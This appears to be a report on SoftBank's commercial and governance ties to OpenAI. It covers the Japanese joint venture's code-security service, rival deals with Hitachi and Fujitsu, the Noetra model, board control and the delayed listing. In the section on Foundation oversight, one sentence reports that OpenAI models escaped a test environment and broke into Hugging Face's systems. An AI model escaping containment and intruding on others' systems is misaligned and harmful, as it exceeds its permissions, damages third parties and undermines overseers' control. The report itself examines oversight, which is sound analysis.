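The venture's most visible product so far is "Patching as a Service", which Masayoshi Son presented on 16 June. It uses OpenAI's models to find security weaknesses in a company's software. The models read the source code, and SoftBank can then test whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they find. The customer receives a report that ranks the problems and recommends remedies. At first SoftBank offered only to advise on the repairs. By the full launch in July, it was also offering to write the patches, test them in a simulated system and install them.

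SoftBank Corp. had tried this on its own systems, with more persuasive results than the count of custom GPTs. It reported examining about 700 of its 1,800 systems and finding 10,500 vulnerabilities, about 4,000 of them serious enough to need fixing quickly (SoftBank Corp., 2026). It did not say how many it already knew about.

Early tests at other companies found about 280 potential vulnerabilities per 10 million lines of code, a quarter of them classed as high-risk, according to SoftBank Corp.'s (2026) July announcement. A trading company said it received its source-code report in two days, whereas its yearly assessments had usually taken about two months. A retailer and a healthcare company also praised the speed. SoftBank chose which comments to publish and did not name the companies, so the comments show that the service can work well but not how well it usually works.

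The 3,000 companies SoftBank has often mentioned in connection with the service are those eligible to use it. ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Son was targeting Japan's top 3,000 companies behind infrastructure such as airports and power systems. About 200 people from 150 companies attended the June presentation, and SoftBank offered them a free diagnosis. It does not appear to have said how many went on to pay.

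The partnership has increased the number of people selling and installing OpenAI's technology. SoftBank Corp. (2026) said in August that a team of 1,000 was bringing the security service to customers, at least 50 times the number of employees Nagasaki had planned for the whole Tokyo office in 2024.

The sales figures are less helpful. SoftBank Corp.'s cloud and AI revenue rose by 37% in the six months to September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* (2026). But that category also includes renting out computing power, which the company named as the main source of growth in the first of those two quarters. The finance chief, Osamu Akiyama, did not mention the OpenAI venture in his overview of the results on SoftBank Corp.'s August call with analysts (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). If Crystal intelligence were already bringing in a lot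 of money from outside customers, he would probably have said so.

### Hitachi's direct deal with OpenAI

The day after Son's presentation, the industrial and technology company Hitachi announced a deal with OpenAI that covered much of the same work. Hitachi (2026) said that its engineers would work with OpenAI's to modernise old computer systems, starting with those of banks and other financial institutions. Many of the people who understand these systems have retired. Codex would read the old code and help work out what each system does, so that engineers could migrate it safely. Hitachi has about 15,000 critical systems in operation in Japan.

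Hitachi also plans to use OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and will try them on its own systems first, as SoftBank did. Hitachi described this as part of OpenAI's own plan for cyber defence in Japan. It did not mention SoftBank or SB OAI Japan. Nagasaki welcomed the deal on behalf of OpenAI Japan.

OpenAI and Hitachi began working together in October 2025, before SB OAI Japan opened. They signed a memorandum that month that included plans for data centres, according to RTTNews' *Hitachi And OpenAI Partner To Advance AI Infrastructure And Sustainable Data Centers*. Three weeks before the June deal, Fujitsu (2026), another of Japan's largest IT companies, added OpenAI's technology to the AI services it sells.

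These companies are likely to compete with the joint venture for customers. In July, SoftBank announced plans for its own service to modernise old systems by rewriting code in newer programming languages and moving it to the cloud. A Japanese bank that wants OpenAI's help with old software may soon be able to get it from either Hitachi or SoftBank.

Priority access may not give SoftBank much of a lead. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026) reported that Hitachi would also get early access to OpenAI's most advanced models. SoftBank may still receive some models sooner.

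This makes commercial sense for OpenAI. Large Japanese companies often have long relationships with the firms that built their computer systems, and a bank that has relied on Hitachi for decades is unlikely to hand its software to a telecoms company just because that company's parent owns OpenAI shares. OpenAI also must give up half of SB OAI Japan's profit, whereas Hitachi and Fujitsu have announced no such joint venture with it.

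### Noetra and the Japanese model

SoftBank Corp. also has other AI suppliers. In February 2025, a week after announcing the partnership, Miyakawa said the company would continue to work with Microsoft, sell Google's Gemini and develop its own Japanese language models. Its most ambitious alternative to OpenAI is now Noetra, a company it leads with Sony, NEC and Honda to develop a Japanese foundation model (a large general model on which others can build more specialised products).

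On 30 June 2026, two weeks after Son's security presentation, the Japanese government selected Noetra for a national programme to develop AI for robots and other machines. The government will provide ¥387.3 billion in the current financial year and up to ¥1 trillion over five years, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, is a senior executive officer at SoftBank Corp. He warned in comments published by Asia Times that foreign language models could expose a company's confidential information, and that a factory run by such a model might have to stop if a foreign government suddenly restricted the model's use.

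Tamba's warning also applies to OpenAI's models, which his own company is selling to the businesses that run Japan's critical infrastructure. Relying on a service that checks code for weaknesses is less risky than relying on one that controls a production line, because a company could keep working without the code checks. But Crystal intelligence is meant to put OpenAI's agents into everyday operations, where a sudden loss of access would do much more harm.

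Asia Times reported that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI, and for now there is little reason to doubt it. Noetra plans to build a model that can handle text, images, video and audio by the 2028 financial year, and one that can interpret physical space by 2030. It expects to open its own computing site, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, in June 2028. The Next Web puts the programme's computing capacity at 140 megawatts, less than 2% of what SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI in Ohio.

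Noetra's first product is a reasoning model that understands Japanese and can serve as the core of AI agents. If it works well, SoftBank Corp. could use it for some of the same jobs as Crystal intelligence. Noetra's 44 investors include Hitachi and Fujitsu, which sell OpenAI's technology, and Daikin and Rakuten, which were among OpenAI's first customers in Japan. They all seem to want a domestic alternative while keeping the American models they use now.

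SoftBank Corp. can also earn money by supplying Noetra. In February 2025, Miyakawa expected Stargate to be one of the tenants of a data centre the company was planning in Sakai, near Osaka. On the August 2026 call, an analyst asked about 140 megawatts at Sakai leased to a company whose name the transcriber could not make out. The matching capacity suggests that the company was Noetra. Akiyama would not discuss individual customers but expected the site to be profitable.

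OpenAI can reach large Japanese companies without SoftBank, and SoftBank Corp. is preparing to depend less on OpenAI, but neither could replace the other immediately. If the partnership ended now, OpenAI would lose a large sales force and a customer that has promised it $3 billion a year. SoftBank Corp. would lose the technology behind its new security service about a year and a half before Noetra's own computing site is due to open.

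SoftBank Group has put so much money into OpenAI's shares that it is much less free to diversify its investments. When a Japanese company buys OpenAI's technology through Hitachi instead of SB OAI Japan, SoftBank Corp. loses a possible sale, but SoftBank Group still benefits as a shareholder in OpenAI.

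## How much say SoftBank has over OpenAI

SoftBank Group owns about 13% of OpenAI Group PBC, but it has no published right to choose any of the company's directors. Any influence it has probably comes from bargaining, mainly over money that OpenAI needed and SoftBank had not yet paid.

### Who appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state. The Foundation can also remove directors, and it keeps both powers for as long as it holds the Class N shares. Only its own board can decide to give them up.

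OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or change its mission. It needs the same approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on electing directors, with exceptions for one class of ordinary shares. OpenAI's management therefore could not offer SoftBank such shares in return for more money unless the Foundation agreed. The Foundation would have to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

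The Foundation does not need to own the most shares to control OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held slightly more than the Foundation when the recapitalization closed in October 2025. Employees and other investors, including SoftBank, held the remaining 47%.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft | SoftBank Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in October 2025 | 26% | about 27% | part of the other 47% |
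| Stake after the $122 billion round of 2026 | about 22% | about 23% | about 13% |
| Can appoint directors | Yes, all of them | No | No |
| Can remove directors | Yes | Only with other shareholders | Only with other shareholders |

*The 2026 stakes of the Foundation and Microsoft are estimates, which assume that neither bought shares in the round.*

Shareholders' one power over the board is to remove a director by a two-thirds vote under the company's certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and legal campaigners. But shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

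If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes removing a director, holders of about 86% of the other shares would have to support the removal. Without SoftBank, the remaining shareholders would have about 65% of all votes, just short of the two-thirds needed. SoftBank could therefore help the Foundation keep a director, as could Microsoft, but it could not install one. SoftBank Group has not said in its purchase announcements what voting rights its shares carry.

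### No board seat and no published veto

None of the directors OpenAI has named represents SoftBank. Two directors joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in 2026; one runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank and the other runs the American financial company BNY, according to the Foundation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano are on the Foundation's board and attend OpenAI Group's board as non-voting observers.

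According to May 2026 reports summarised by the news aggregator Particle News (2026), SoftBank had neither a board seat nor observer rights at OpenAI, which worried people inside SoftBank. These people are unnamed, but their account is consistent with OpenAI's published list of directors.

SoftBank may be able to veto a few of OpenAI's financial decisions, but this is hard to establish. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to block decisions such as issuing shares that would rank ahead of theirs. SoftBank Group mentioned no such right when it announced its 2026 investment, but neither company appears to have published the investment agreements.

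SoftBank Group disclosed one financial privilege in the 2025 agreement, a "1x liquidation preference". If someone bought OpenAI or the company closed down, SoftBank could claim its money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. This protects SoftBank against some losses but gives it no control over how OpenAI operates. The preference also seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that all its shareholders own the same type of stock.

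On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests, so even a director chosen by SoftBank could not lawfully put SoftBank's interests first when deciding whether a model was safe to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release. Son chairs Stargate, and SoftBank companies own half of the Japanese joint venture, but neither gives SoftBank a vote on OpenAI's board.

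### The $20 billion condition

SoftBank probably had the most bargaining power in 2025, when it had not yet paid most of the large sum it had promised OpenAI. Under the March agreement, SoftBank Group would make a second payment of up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Otherwise it would pay $10 billion.

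OpenAI therefore risked losing up to $20 billion, half of the total commitment. SoftBank's own contribution would have fallen by less, because co-investors supplied part of the larger sum. SoftBank paid $22.5 billion in December, $12.5 billion more than it would have owed if OpenAI had missed the deadline.

An economic waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits and in what order. OpenAI's old rules capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit everything above the caps. After the recapitalization, investors held shares with no cap on their value. SoftBank's condition, as published, concerned how profits were divided and did not require the nonprofit to give up control of OpenAI.

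The plan to restructure also came before SoftBank's condition. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing it in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That December, OpenAI published its proposal, which would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

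OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Officials have a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI's chair also wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company had made several changes after talking to both officials.

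OpenAI still removed the profit caps, as investors wanted, and completed the recapitalization on 28 October. The two attorneys general had first secured 20 concessions, including the Foundation's power over appointments and the safety committee's power to stop a release, which preserved a large part of the nonprofit's control. SoftBank made its full payment two months after the recapitalization.

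SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish its restructuring quickly. It probably affected the timing more than the content, since OpenAI already wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. The deadline may also have given the attorneys general leverage, because a long legal fight with either of them could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

SoftBank's threat to pay less had also weakened by the autumn, because OpenAI's valuation had risen well above the price agreed in March. If SoftBank had reduced its payment, it would have given up the chance to buy some OpenAI shares at that lower price.

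### Did investors weaken the safety mission?

Critics of the restructuring argued that nonprofit control existed to protect OpenAI's mission from this kind of financial pressure. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written in April 2025, described a structure meant to use market forces without letting them "overwhelm its charitable purpose". The critics argued that if OpenAI changed that structure to attract investors, it would already have put market forces ahead of that purpose.

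The final arrangement supports part of this argument. Under the old structure, the mission took priority over profit in all the company's decisions. It now has that priority only in safety and security decisions, so directors can weigh it against shareholders' interests in other decisions, such as how to lobby governments. The nonprofit also lost its right to profits above the caps and its special authority over AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half the company's shares.

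OpenAI replies that the Foundation still controls the business and now has far more money for charity. Taylor valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion and argued that commercial success would pay for its work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI risks.

The critics see the same financial link as a danger. The Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed over caution.

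The two sides also disagree about whether the Foundation uses its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's court testimony in May 2026 partly contradicts this. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance, although the dates and reasons are not public.

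The same review found no evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. It questioned how much the committee had known before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards. The Foundation has since added Christiano to its board and the safety committee.

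Weak oversight by the Foundation would not necessarily give investors more power. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that if the Foundation's directors put the business first, their power over appointments would mainly protect them against large shareholders. In that case, OpenAI's leaders would gain more than SoftBank. Critics make a good case that the demand for investment changed who profits from OpenAI, but they have not shown that SoftBank influenced any particular safety decision.

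### The delayed listing

An OpenAI stock market listing would make SoftBank's debts easier to manage and give SoftBank's shares in the company a public price. According to *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银* (杨, 2026), Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese banking group Resona Holdings, thought this would also help investors value SoftBank's other private holdings. Investors usually value SoftBank Group at less than the total value of its holdings, and Takei expected a listing to narrow that discount.

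In exchange, SoftBank's preferred shares would automatically become ordinary shares, so it would no longer have first claim on its money if OpenAI failed.

The New York Times reported on 25 June 2026 that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). SoftBank's shares fell by 13% the next day, their largest one-day fall since August 2024. Hopes of an early OpenAI listing had helped SoftBank overtake Toyota in market value (IANS, *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay*, 2026).

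SoftBank's shares fell partly because of the delay and partly because technology shares were falling across Asia. Japan's Nikkei 225 index lost 4.2% that day, but SoftBank was its worst performer, which suggests investors took the report seriously.

The IPO delay was not clearly against SoftBank's interests at that stage. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SoftBank would benefit from a higher price if it could wait.

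In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for a different reason, telling Fortune that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

Altman had an incentive to present the delay as a matter of principle, and OpenAI had been considering a delay since at least June, when market conditions were a major concern. Still, he was publicly postponing something SoftBank's investors badly wanted. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% the following Monday (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*), although AI shares were falling generally. No published account shows that SoftBank tried to change Altman's mind.

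A listing could also change who controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights would survive a listing. If they did not, a 13% stake could give SoftBank much more influence.

### Less to withhold and more to lose

SoftBank has much less bargaining power now that it has paid the $64.6 billion. It already had less leverage under the 2026 agreement than under the 2025 one, since SoftBank Group announced only "customary closing conditions" and no restructuring target.

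SoftBank also appears to be a minor investor in OpenAI's latest round. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SoftBank's shrinking OpenAI check signals a shift in AI deal sizing* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that SoftBank was discussing investing only hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be less than 5% of the round if OpenAI raises the $20 billion it hopes for, and OpenAI could probably find that money elsewhere.

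SoftBank increasingly depends on OpenAI's success. Gains on its OpenAI stake drove a profit of ¥1.83 trillion in the first three months of 2026, while its other investments did poorly, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026). If SoftBank publicly refused to invest more, other investors might lose confidence in OpenAI, and SoftBank's stake would fall in value.

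SoftBank still has some bargaining power outside the boardroom. OpenAI would struggle to replace SB Energy's planned Ohio campus quickly, and it benefits from SoftBank's sales staff in Japan. Both could help SoftBank negotiate over rent, construction dates or access to new products. But SB Energy needs OpenAI as a tenant, so carrying out a threat to abandon the campus would be expensive.

OpenAI also recently put off revenue while SoftBank still owed it money. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion it owed three days later.

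This is only weak evidence against the view that investors dictate releases, because SoftBank had already agreed to make the payment and there is no public sign that it wanted OpenAI to release the model. An investor with so much at stake might well prefer a delay to a serious accident.
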